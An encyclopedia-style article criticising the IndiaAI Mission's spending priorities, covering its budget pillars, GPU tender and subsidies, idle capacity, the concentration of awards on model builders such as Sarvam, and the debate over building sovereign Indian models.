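# Criticisms of the IndiaAI Mission's spending priorities

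## What the IndiaAI Mission funds and how its money moves

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's national programme for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. A crore is 10 million, and ₹1 crore was then worth roughly $120,000. The largest share goes to computing power, and most of the computing subsidy promised so far supports companies that build Indian AI models. Researchers, entrepreneurs and commentators have objected to those choices, to the small sum for safety and to the slow pace of spending.

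The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for the mission, and IndiaAI, a division of the ministry's Digital India Corporation, runs it. The government's announcement on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, lists the mission's aims as wider access to computing, better data, home-grown models, more AI talent, risk capital for startups and "tech sovereignty". MeitY gave more specific targets to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the MPs who examine its budget, and the committee published them in *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). The mission is to make available at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run large AI models, and to add 3,000 more as "sovereign" infrastructure. It is also to produce 15 to 20 Indian models, support 13,500 students, set up 570 teaching labs and finance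 1,050 startups.

### The seven pillars

MeitY divides the outlay into seven spending categories, which it calls pillars, plus a reserve for overheads. The sums below come from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a question in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament.

| Pillar | Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
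| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses and labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Public data fit for AI use | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety tools and guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |
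| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 10,371.92 | |

Compute and the Innovation Centre together account for 63% of planned spending, though actual spending may differ. The blog veda.ng compared the ministry's later replies to Parliament and found the outlay for each pillar but no figures for actual spending on each.

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The most common kind is the large language model (LLM), which works with text. The most capable foundation models at a given time are called frontier models, and American and Chinese companies make them. The mission's goal is sovereign models, which are built and controlled in India, though people disagree about whether the chips and data centres must also be under Indian control. A company can instead start from an open-weight model, whose maker has published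 its trained parameters so that others can run and modify it. Changing that model's skills or behaviour through further training, known as post-training, costs far less than training a model from scratch.

### The GPU tender and the subsidy

Private companies own most of the GPUs the mission uses and keep them in their own data centres. The government sets a price for using them and pays part of the customer's bill.

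IndiaAI invited bids on 16 August 2024, and 19 cloud and data-centre companies had responded by the 28 November deadline. According to the National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2025), 13 of them passed an initial check and presented to a technical committee. Ten qualified, and their price bids were opened on 22 January 2025.

Companies bidding to supply GPUs quote an hourly price for each type of chip, and the lowest quote for a type is its L1 price. Those that win approval become empanelled providers. Bidding reopens every quarter, and under the terms in MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) a newcomer must match or undercut the existing L1 price. The average quote in the first round was ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, which MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) put at 42% below market prices. That implies a market price of around ₹200, but MeitY did not say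 which sellers it had compared.

Applicants request GPU time through an online portal that opened in March 2025. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a public-policy think tank, lists who may apply: recognised startups with AI experience, small and medium-sized firms, government bodies, and researchers with an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) or an equivalent record. They submit a project proposal and estimate the hours they need. On the portal, IndiaAI promises automatic approval for requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days. Larger requests go to the Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee, which accepts them until the 25th of each month and publishes its approvals on the 10th of the next.

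The mission's compute subsidy covers up to 40% of the rental for ordinary work, such as running a finished model or building an application on one. It covers 100% for training a foundation model, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, which relays a report by the news site Moneycontrol.

A government release of May 2025, as reproduced by veda.ng, lists an on-demand L1 price of ₹153 for one hour on an Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies use to train large models. For ordinary work, the mission pays 40% of that, or ₹61.20, and the user pays ₹91.80. If the user is training a foundation model at the full rate of support, the mission pays the whole ₹153. The provider earns ₹153 either way. A user who commits for a month gets a lower L1 price of ₹134.10, of which the mission pays 40%, or ₹53.64, for ordinary work.

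In July 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that an H100 cost ₹92 an hour and the average GPU about ₹65, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. Both are subsidised rates. The ₹92 is what the user pays after the 40% subsidy, and the ₹65 is close to 60% of the average L1 price.

The 100% support rate is harder to confirm. Outlook Business reports full support, but the same article puts the largest single award, to the model builder Sarvam, at ₹98.68 crore against a project cost of ₹246.71 crore, or 40%. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* also describes convertible instruments, linked to the subsidised compute, that would give the government a small share of the company, so the support is not always a plain grant.

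In the early rounds, providers carried the risk that nobody would rent their chips. In the latest round, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government will instead buy five years of GPU time and pass it on to users as they apply. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes officials who concede that Indian demand is too low and want providers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. If the government buys every hour of every chip at the average L1 price of ₹115 an hour, the bill would be about ₹5,040 crore. The entire compute pillar has ₹4,563 crore, so the government will have to buy fewer hours, use cheaper chips, or find money elsewhere.

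### What the GPU counts measure

In early 2025, the ten qualified bidders offered 18,693 GPUs. MeitY reported that 14,461 of them were already in the bidders' data centres. For those chips, the tender gave subsidised users access to existing capacity and added nothing to the country's supply. By March 2025, MeitY was giving a lower count of 14,517 GPUs on offer at L1 prices.

The figure of about 34,000 came a few months later, after a second round. In his July reply, Vaishnaw put it at 34,381 GPUs "onboarded" from 14 providers. GPUs can be onboarded, meaning brought into the scheme, before they are installed. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reported that about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs had been installed around the time of a review meeting on 16 June. Providers had six months from their letter of intent to install their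 GPUs. Two of the first ten, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not yet deployed theirs and pointed out that their deadline was 7 August.

The latest headline count, 38,231, is also a count of GPUs onboarded, which are not necessarily running. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, gave it to Parliament in March 2026 (IANS, 2026). It excludes GPUs that private companies and universities own outside the scheme, but it is often treated as a broader measure. For example, Menon (2026) wrote in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, a PRS Legislative Research brief, that India's "national compute capacity" had crossed 38,000 GPUs by December 2025.

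Far fewer GPUs are in use than have been committed. The Economic Times obtained a letter from IndiaAI to its providers which, as cited by veda.ng, lists 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 assigned to users and 7,418 in use. The Takshashila Institution had counted 15,114 "in use" in February 2026, with just over 300 users. That is about double the letter's figure for use and closer to its figure for assignment, so the think tank may have been counting GPUs that projects had reserved.

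Separately, by August 2026 the ministry had got as far as issuing a purchase order for a government-run system of about 1.1 exaflops (roughly a billion billion calculations a second) at a government data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

### Outlay, budget and spending

The ₹10,371.92 crore is a ceiling on the mission's total spending. Each year the Finance Ministry decides how much of it the mission may use, first in a budget estimate before the financial year starts in April and then in a revised estimate during the year. Agencies receive grants as they need them, and any money they have not spent by the end of March lapses. The parliamentary committee's report gives the amounts.

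| ₹ crore | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY's request | 551.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Budget estimate | 551.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Revised estimate | 173 | 800 | n/a |
| Actual spending | 19.24 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) | n/a |

*India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, May 2026), citing a reply to the Rajya Sabha, reports that the government had released ₹21.79 crore in 2024-25, ₹379.15 crore in 2025-26 and nothing yet for 2026-27. It presents this as the mission's first two years, but the two releases add up to ₹400.94 crore, exactly the total that veda.ng takes from a reply of 13 February 2026 with a cut-off of 9 February. The 2025-26 figure therefore leaves out the last seven weeks of that financial year, and 2026-27 had not begun. By the cut-off, after nearly two years, IndiaAI had received 3.9% of the outlay. To use up even the revised estimate, it would have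 had to draw another ₹421 crore by the end of March.

MeitY said it spent the early phase setting up institutions, consulting interested parties and writing guidelines, and that work had "accelerated in recent months". The slow start led to smaller budgets. The Finance Ministry cut MeitY's 2025-26 allocation because several schemes, including IndiaAI, had spent little in the first two quarters. MeitY told the committee that the Finance Ministry had considered past spending, existing liabilities and the approved outlay when setting the 2026-27 allocation, and that MeitY would ask for more at the revised stage. The MPs were not satisfied and asked why spending was low. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reported that they also raised concerns about delays in procuring GPUs.

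Ankush Sabharwal, who heads the AI company CoRover, argued in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) that ₹1,000 crore is 25% more than the mission actually spent the year before, which he put at ₹800 crore. But ₹800 crore was the revised estimate, and the year was not over. Even if the mission spends both amounts in full, its total spending will reach about ₹1,819 crore by March 2027. That is 17.5% of the outlay and would leave more than ₹8,500 crore for the last two years.

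The subsidy figures are also confusing, because the mission commits money to approved projects long before paying it out. On IndiaAI's portal page *Number of Our Users*, the compute subsidy "allocated" stood at about ₹1,326 crore in May 2026. This is committed money, and it is more than three times the roughly ₹401 crore IndiaAI had received for all purposes by February. Both figures can be correct if projects use their GPU-hours over many months. A February 2026 budget note from the Takshashila Institution called an earlier subsidy total of over ₹1,100 crore "disbursed", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East called it "spent". Neither can be right, because IndiaAI had not received that much money.

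Sanctioned GPU-hours are computing time that the mission has approved, whether or not anyone has used it. ANI reported in August 2026 that 93.18 lakh GPU-hours had been sanctioned across 237 projects with subsidised compute, about what 1,060 GPUs would deliver running constantly for a year. Dividing the ₹1,326 crore subsidy by those hours gives more than ₹1,400 an hour, about nine times the full L1 price of an H100, so the two official totals cannot cover the same projects. The hours most likely leave out the big foundation-model awards, since Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs alone would use about 179 lakh hours over the six months that veda.ng reports.

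## GPU subsidies: what they buy and who benefits

Critics of the computing subsidies disagree with each other. Some think the budget is far too small to produce a frontier model, while others complain that most of the GPUs are idle. Critics also object to who gets the money, and to spending it on computing instead of data.

### The size of the budget

In September 2025, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein warned that the mission might end up irrelevant. According to Aryan's *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges* (2025), they wrote that the government had spread its money thinly over a handful of startups and that the fund "barely registers globally". They expected American companies to win the Indian market with discounted products, as in earlier waves of technology. A bigger training subsidy would not solve this, since an Indian company can build a good model and still lose its customers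 to a cheaper one.

India invests far less in AI than the US. According to Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026), private capital accounts for much of the gap, which a government programme cannot close. Tyagi's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* (2026) compares the mission's 38,000 GPUs with the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s at Meta alone. At $25,000 to $40,000 per H100, Meta's chips would cost $32–52 billion.

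In July 2026 the Indian cabinet also approved Semicon 2.0, a chipmaking support programme, with an outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore (₹127,000 crore) (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026). That is 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay. *India pledges $20 billion to boost chips and smartphones* (Stan, 2026) puts the Semicon 2.0 figure at $13.3 billion. At the same exchange rate, the mission's five-year outlay is now worth about $1.1 billion, down from $1.25 billion at approval. Much of the mission's money pays for the use of imported chips.

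Public money for AI is also available outside the mission. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) also covers the Research, Development and Innovation Fund, which has ₹1 lakh crore over six years for cheap loans and equity investments in several fields, including AI.

Das and Aryan (2025) reported in *Push for more AI funds* that AI infrastructure providers and technology startups wanted the government to double the mission's outlay. A senior official said MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one. The providers stood to gain, because part of the extra money would have gone on renting more of their GPUs.

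By September 2026 a larger sum was under discussion, a ₹20,000 crore National Frontier AI and Compute Fund. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), it was still a proposal at the end of that month, and the government had not yet set its rules. K.B.S. Sidhu, a retired senior civil servant, wrote to the IT minister asking him to publish quarterly figures on the use of India's existing AI computing capacity. That seems a sensible condition. The mission will have spent at most 17.5% of its current outlay by March 2027, so a larger one would change little until it spends faster.

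### What Sarvam's GPUs could train

The award to Sarvam gives some idea of what the existing budget can buy. The company was to get 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The bill was ₹246.71 crore, roughly $30 million. A price list from PIB, the government's press office, gives the L1 (lowest-bid) price in the first tender for the fastest version of the H100, reserved for six months, as ₹139 an hour. At that price, the bill covers 17.7 million GPU-hours, or 4,096 GPUs running for 180 days.

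An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. In practice a large training run might achieve 40% of that, or 3.96 × 10^14. A rough estimate of the total is therefore:

17.7 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.96 × 10^14 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations

This figure is unofficial and assumes that every GPU ran the whole time, but it is close to the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By this estimate, Sarvam's allotment could supply a quarter of that number.

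The comparison leaves out most of a frontier lab's costs. Before the final training run, a lab pays for experiments, failed attempts, training data and researchers. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so a company without those algorithms gets a weaker model from the same number of operations. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for the research that produces these algorithms. Sarvam had to divide its GPU time between at least two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

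Bernstein's complaint about spreading the money thinly is more convincing than its complaint about the total. The whole compute pillar could pay about 18 bills the size of Sarvam's over five years. The government has selected 20 model proposals, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Eight are for small language models, which need much less, but funding the other 12 at Sarvam's scale would take two-thirds of the pillar. Even then, each company would have enough for one serious training effort and little for the research that should come before it.

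### Why GPUs are idle

In October 2026, Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon wrote in Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* that India's domestic computing capacity was "severely underutilized", even at subsidised rates. Officials had told Business Standard much the same earlier that month. According to IndiaAI's letter to its providers, users were running only 22% of the GPUs committed.

In 2025, officials worried instead about a shortage, when providers had yet to install many of the approved GPUs and Outlook Business reported warnings of a short-term "supply crunch". Since then, supply has grown faster than demand.

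A programme can be too small to train frontier models even when most of its chips are idle. A frontier training run needs thousands of similar GPUs, linked by a fast network, for months. Idle GPUs of several types, spread across the data centres of 14 companies, cannot support such a run. Very few Indian companies have the staff, data and money to attempt one.

Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, told Singh (2026) for *India's AI compute race* that more than 60% of the startups requesting access want GPUs for inference, or running a finished model. Yet he estimated that training takes about 80% of the GPU-hours. If he is right, the mission depends on a few large customers to keep its GPUs in use, and when one of them finishes a training run, no customer of the same size can replace it.

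The terms of access also put users off. Kate complained of a seven-day limit on leases, which is risky for a company partway through adapting a model. The limit cannot apply to everyone, since Sarvam's lease was for six months. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an earlier government AI supercomputer. He said researchers need guarantees of reliable service that they can plan around.

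Subbarao also thinks too many of the GPUs suit inference better than frontier training. He may be right about later rounds, but not about the first, in which H100s and the newer H200s made up 77% of the 18,693 GPUs on offer, by Business Standard's count.

India has had underused GPUs before. Tyagi reports that GPU use in the country's national supercomputing facilities fell from about 60% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. He argues that companies buy computing power once they have customers for it, and that the government should rent GPUs for users and buy domestic AI products instead of owning chips. The mission already rents most of its GPUs, which has protected it from paying for idle ones, but its latest tender gives up much of that protection.

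### What the providers gain

Yotta Data Services dominated the first round, offering 9,216 GPUs, or 49% of the total. E2E Networks offered 1,353 (7%) and NxtGen 1,088 (6%). The GPU counts for these three, the earliest suppliers, come from Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress*. Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the five other bidders shared the remaining 38%.

Providers earn nothing from offering a GPU until somebody rents it, and the tender rules determine who gets customers first. IndiaAI sends all requests for a type of GPU to the company with the lowest bid until that company has no capacity left, and then the other approved providers take turns. A provider must also have connected its machines to the government's portal, which only Yotta, E2E and NxtGen had done by late April 2025.

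Yotta gained most from the early awards because it supplied Sarvam. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a news report reposted on a forum, put the total allocated at 4,423 GPUs, of which 4,096 (93%) were Sarvam's. That was in 2025, and Yotta's share has probably fallen as other model builders have received awards. IndiaAI's portal lists the provider for each allocation but gives totals only for the scheme as a whole.

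Defenders of these payments usually point to the very low prices that providers accept. PIB's list shows that E2E bid ₹170 an hour for a single H100, 65% below the listed "market price" of ₹480. For a set of eight, E2E bid the same price per GPU, but the official discount rose to 88% because the listed market price was ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 per GPU. Bids in other categories were not always as low. Locuz won the category for eight H100s of a slower type at ₹1,246 per GPU, more than seven times E2E's price.

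Still, E2E's ₹170 is well below even the lower market figure, and under the original terms the provider lost money on every unused hour. The plan to buy five years of GPU time moves that risk to the state. An official explained this to Business Standard using the example of an AMD MI300X, a rival to the H100, at ₹168 an hour. The state pays ₹168 per hour of actual use if users take up every hour, and ₹336 if they take up half. At the 22% usage rate in IndiaAI's letter, it would pay about ₹750, less whatever it recovers from users.

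The official market price for renting the same chip by the hour is ₹378. On these figures, the bulk purchase is cheaper than the market only if users take at least 44% of the hours. Tyagi's utilisation figure for the national supercomputers, 57%, is above that threshold, but the mission's own recent utilisation is below it. The existing arrangement is cheaper than the bulk purchase whenever use is below 100%, because the state pays the L1 price only when somebody runs the chip. The case for the bulk purchase depends on whether providers would refuse to install more GPUs without a guarantee, and it is not obvious why the mission needs 10,000 more while so many are idle.

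Officials present the guarantee partly as a way to help providers attract investors. The providers also proposed selling spare GPU time abroad. This would reduce waste, but the buyers may not be the ones the Indian government intends. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI developers, who are short of chips, to be keen to rent the spare capacity for as long as American export controls allow remote access.

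### Which users get the subsidy

The news site ThePrint analysed 304 approvals on IndiaAI's compute portal, updated to 8 October 2026. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites ThePrint's figures for committed subsidy. The table adds what is left for other users.

| Recipient | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model builders (16 approvals) | 1,058 | 83% |
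| Government departments and state-owned companies | about 159 | 12.5% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | 10.14 | 0.8% |
| Everyone else | about 48 | 3.7% |
| Total | 1,275 | 100% |

The total is lower than the ₹1,326 crore listed on the portal in May. The mission may have cancelled or reduced some awards since then, or ThePrint may have counted differently. The official total of GPU-hours can't be used to check, because it appears to leave out the big model awards. The pattern is still clear, since the Takshashila Institution had already found in February that over 85% of the subsidy was going to Indian generative AI models.

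Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 were with government bodies and 46 with startups and small firms, according to Lokmat Times (2026). Model builders have few projects, but their average award is ₹66 crore, compared with about ₹0.75 crore for everyone else. Some researchers received as little as ₹18.

Part of this difference is unavoidable, since training a large model takes thousands of GPUs while many research projects need only a few. The subsidy rate widens the difference, because model builders can get 100% of their costs and other users only 40%. But even if all 16 awards were at 100%, paying 40% instead would still have given model builders two-thirds of the money.

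Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that supporting Indian models is a legitimate goal. They object to committees choosing a few companies while researchers and small firms struggle to get access, because an industry needs many people trying things and failing. But Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Singh that India should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players" because the benefits of scale are so large in frontier AI. He would include academic consortia and research laboratories as well as startups.

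So many GPUs are idle that Sarvam is not taking machines a university would otherwise use. The more likely reasons researchers get only 0.8% of the subsidy are the application process, the eligibility rules and the 60% of the bill they must pay themselves. Subbarao suggests giving researchers in safety and Indian languages a basic allocation with very little paperwork. Increasing researchers' total subsidy tenfold would cost about ₹91 crore more, which is less than the subsidy recorded for Sarvam alone.

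The public may get something back from the largest awards. Free Press Journal reported that the state's planned 1–2% stake in Sarvam was tied to a funding round valuing the company at $1.5 billion. On paper, the stake would be worth $15–30 million, about as much as the state's support for the company.

It is less clear whether the public should also care what Sarvam sells. In November 2026 the company drew criticism for offering customers access to Chinese open-weight models. The government denied any misuse of the mission's support, and Sarvam said its commercial platform runs on GPUs bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). If Sarvam is right, the subsidy did not pay for the service directly, though it did help build the company.

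### Computing or data

Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, thinks the mission is buying the wrong thing. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) applies a standard test for subsidies, whether the thing would happen anyway. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, and that a GPU is close to scrap after about eight years. But human data in Indian languages is getting scarcer, because machine-written text is filling the web, privacy law is making collection more expensive, and the last speakers of some languages are dying.

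He would keep the GPU subsidy but wants additional money to go toward recording speakers, with their consent, and digitizing court records, university theses and All India Radio tapes. The mission's total five-year budget for its datasets pillar is smaller than the bill for Sarvam's GPUs.

The evidence on falling costs mostly supports his argument. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and about 0.04 cents a question less than 18 months later. A country willing to use last year's capabilities can save a lot of money by waiting.

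But better algorithms can make a given level of AI ability cheaper even while hardware gets more expensive, and memory chips, which GPUs also need, are in short supply. The market researcher IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026), says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, and expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29%. Sahdev's claim that computing reliably gets cheaper by itself is therefore too strong for anyone renting or buying hardware this year. A company that wants to compete at the frontier also cannot wait for prices to fall, because its rivals will have moved on.

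The same uncertainty affects the five-year GPU purchase. A fixed price would protect the government if the shortage continues, but if rental prices fall, the government would be locked into overpaying for ageing chips.

Sahdev's case for spending on data is strongest where delay would cause a permanent loss. Some speakers may die before they are recorded, whereas a ministry can still rent a better GPU in 2030. His other examples are less urgent because most paper archives will survive the next few years, though in worse condition. He does not estimate how much each extra rupee spent on data would improve an Indian model. Singh's interviews suggest that practitioners expect a large effect. Subbarao told her that 50,000 H100s "will not save you" if the collection of Indian-language text is thin. Doubling the datasets pillar's budget would cost about ₹200 crore, far less than the mission has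 left unspent.

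## The case for Indian language models and the record of Sarvam

Most of the committed computing subsidy goes to builders of Indian foundation models, so the case for the mission's spending depends on whether India needs its own models. Supporters argue that foreign models work poorly or are expensive to use in Indian languages, that foreign governments can cut off access, and that engineers learn more from building models than from buying them.

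### Indian languages

AI companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text. A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is built from sample text. If most of that sample is English, the tokenizer splits Hindi or Tamil words into more tokens than English ones, so the same sentence costs more to process in those languages. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* compares the number of tokens per word that three open-weight models use in English and several Indian languages. Google's Gemma 3 used fewer than Meta's Llama 3.1 or Mistral Small 3.1, from the French company Mistral. Open Magazine's *Cultural Innovation* also objects that foreign models are trained mostly on Western, English-language data and perform poorly in languages with little text online.

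But Sarvam itself built Sarvam-Translate, which covers all 22 officially recognised Indian languages, by adapting a foreign model, Gemma 3. It chose a version with only four billion parameters to keep costs down. The product is useful, which is a better argument for spending on data and post-training than for training from scratch. The main exception is the tokenizer, which is difficult to change after training, so a company that adapts someone else's model usually inherits its token costs.

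### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working. The government was reacting to a report, unrelated to India, that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking.

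The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Washington lifted them on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use, came back first for a group of American organisations. In exchange for the lifting of the restrictions, Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, work on standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

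S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, was in Washington on 25 June, while the ban was still in force. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that India asked for protection against abrupt cutoffs and that the US gave assurances that trusted partners would have consistent access. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, told Indians not to confuse access with ownership and called the ban a "good instigation" for more people to see the need for sovereignty, according to Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026).

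The ban showed that a foreign government can take a model away from Indian users within hours, over a matter that doesn't involve India. But building an Indian model is only one way to guard against this. During the ban, users could switch to Anthropic's older models or to another company's. Nobody abroad can switch off an open-weight model that already runs on Indian servers. The remaining risk is that foreign developers stop publishing their best models, leaving India with ageing ones. In that case, an Indian model would help only if it were at least as good as the last open-weight model India had downloaded.

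### Skills, and the case for applications

Defenders of Indian models with modest results often point to what the builders learned. StartupTalky quotes one supporter from AI4Bharat, an Indian-language research group: "The model is not the work—the process is." Training from scratch teaches a team to assemble trillions of tokens of text and keep thousands of GPUs working together, skills that post-training mostly doesn't teach. If better algorithms drive most progress in AI, as Kaplan argues, such expertise is valuable. But researchers and students receive 0.8% of the computing subsidy, and a programme designed to spread skills would give them more.

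Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, thinks India should leave building large language models (LLMs) to others. In May 2024 he said that people with capital could build the next LLM while India worked on uses that would reach every citizen, according to Northeast Herald's *India aims to be the AI use-case capital of the world*. He made the same case in August 2026, saying that infrastructure "eventually gets commoditised" and that the value then moves to applications, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models* replies that he misunderstands what building a model takes, and that innovation now matters more than endless resources.

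Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, warned in November 2026 that dependence on foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", in the words of Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). His disagreement with Nilekani is partly about the future market. Nilekani is right if many companies keep selling similar models cheaply, because India can then change suppliers whenever one becomes unreliable. Falling prices and the large supply of open-weight models support his view. The June restrictions support Raghavan's, because they hit the most capable models, which are the hardest to replace.

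### Partial sovereignty

Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) takes a position between the two. It points out that powerful open models already run on ordinary consumer hardware and that developers can switch between providers. It recommends that the government support such tools and follow a rule of "public money, public code", so that any Indian developer can build on the models the state funds. It also warns that few people will use the mission's models unless developers can easily find and deploy them.

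Small models fit this approach, and eight of the mission's 20 selected proposals are for them. They are cheap to run and may be enough for translation or a voice service, but they cannot replace a frontier model for difficult programming or research.

Critics also question how sovereign an Indian model can be when it is trained on imported chips. Business Today (2026), in a profile of Sarvam, includes the argument that India must build sovereignty "across all these layers". But dependence on imported chips is a less immediate risk than dependence on a foreign company's online service, because a ban on chip exports would stop India from expanding its data centres but the GPUs already there would keep running, as would any model whose weights India holds. A Chinese or French model on the same machines would also keep running, but training its own model gives India control over the training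 data, the tokenizer and the next version.

Control over a model's next version matters most in sectors such as defence. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may ask critical sectors, including defence and aerospace, to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. This would give Indian developers customers, though it could leave those sectors with weaker tools.

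### Sarvam-M

Sarvam released its first widely debated model, Sarvam-M, on 23 May 2025. The M stands for Mistral. According to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*, Sarvam built the model on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters.

Sarvam then post-trained it in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Sarvam used a sequence of datasets covering instructions, mathematics and programming, chose problems by difficulty and designed separate rewards for different tasks. It used the GRPO algorithm, which generates several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average.

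Sarvam AI found that its new model scored on average 20% higher than the original on Indian-language tests, 21.6% higher on mathematics and 17.6% higher on programming. These are relative gains, so a 20% improvement would raise a score from 50 to 60. The largest gain, 86%, was on school-level mathematics problems in an Indian language written in Latin letters, as many Indians type. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* reports that the new model was about 1% less accurate than the original on English and general-knowledge questions.

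Deedy Das, an investor at the American venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, posted that Sarvam-M had "a mere 23 downloads" two days after its release. He called this "embarrassing" for a company valued at $1 billion and compared the model with Dia, an open-source model by two Korean students that had about 200,000 downloads in a month.

StartupTalky reports 334 downloads, also for the first two days. The two figures probably differ because the count was rising and was read at different hours. Das's comparison still holds with the higher figure, since 334 in two days is 167 a day and Dia averaged more than 6,000. But Dia is a small speech-generation model that a hobbyist can run on a home computer, while Sarvam-M is much larger and needs expensive hardware.

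A download count also misses people who use a model through its maker's website or programming interface. One company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. DeepakNess' *Trying the Sarvam-M 24B Indic LLM* favours the model for translating a website, and attributes the low count to poor marketing and to the fact that most Indians who use AI never download a model. The count is still reasonable evidence that few developers wanted to run Sarvam-M themselves. The *sarvam-m* page on AIKosh, the government's own repository, lists 1,963 views and only 76 downloads.

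Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, defended Sarvam by arguing that instant success isn't necessary, according to Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M*. Raghavan called Sarvam-M an "important stepping stone" towards sovereign AI. Sarvam has since withdrawn the model from its main programming interface and tells users to move to Sarvam-105B, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M (Reasoning LLM)* page.

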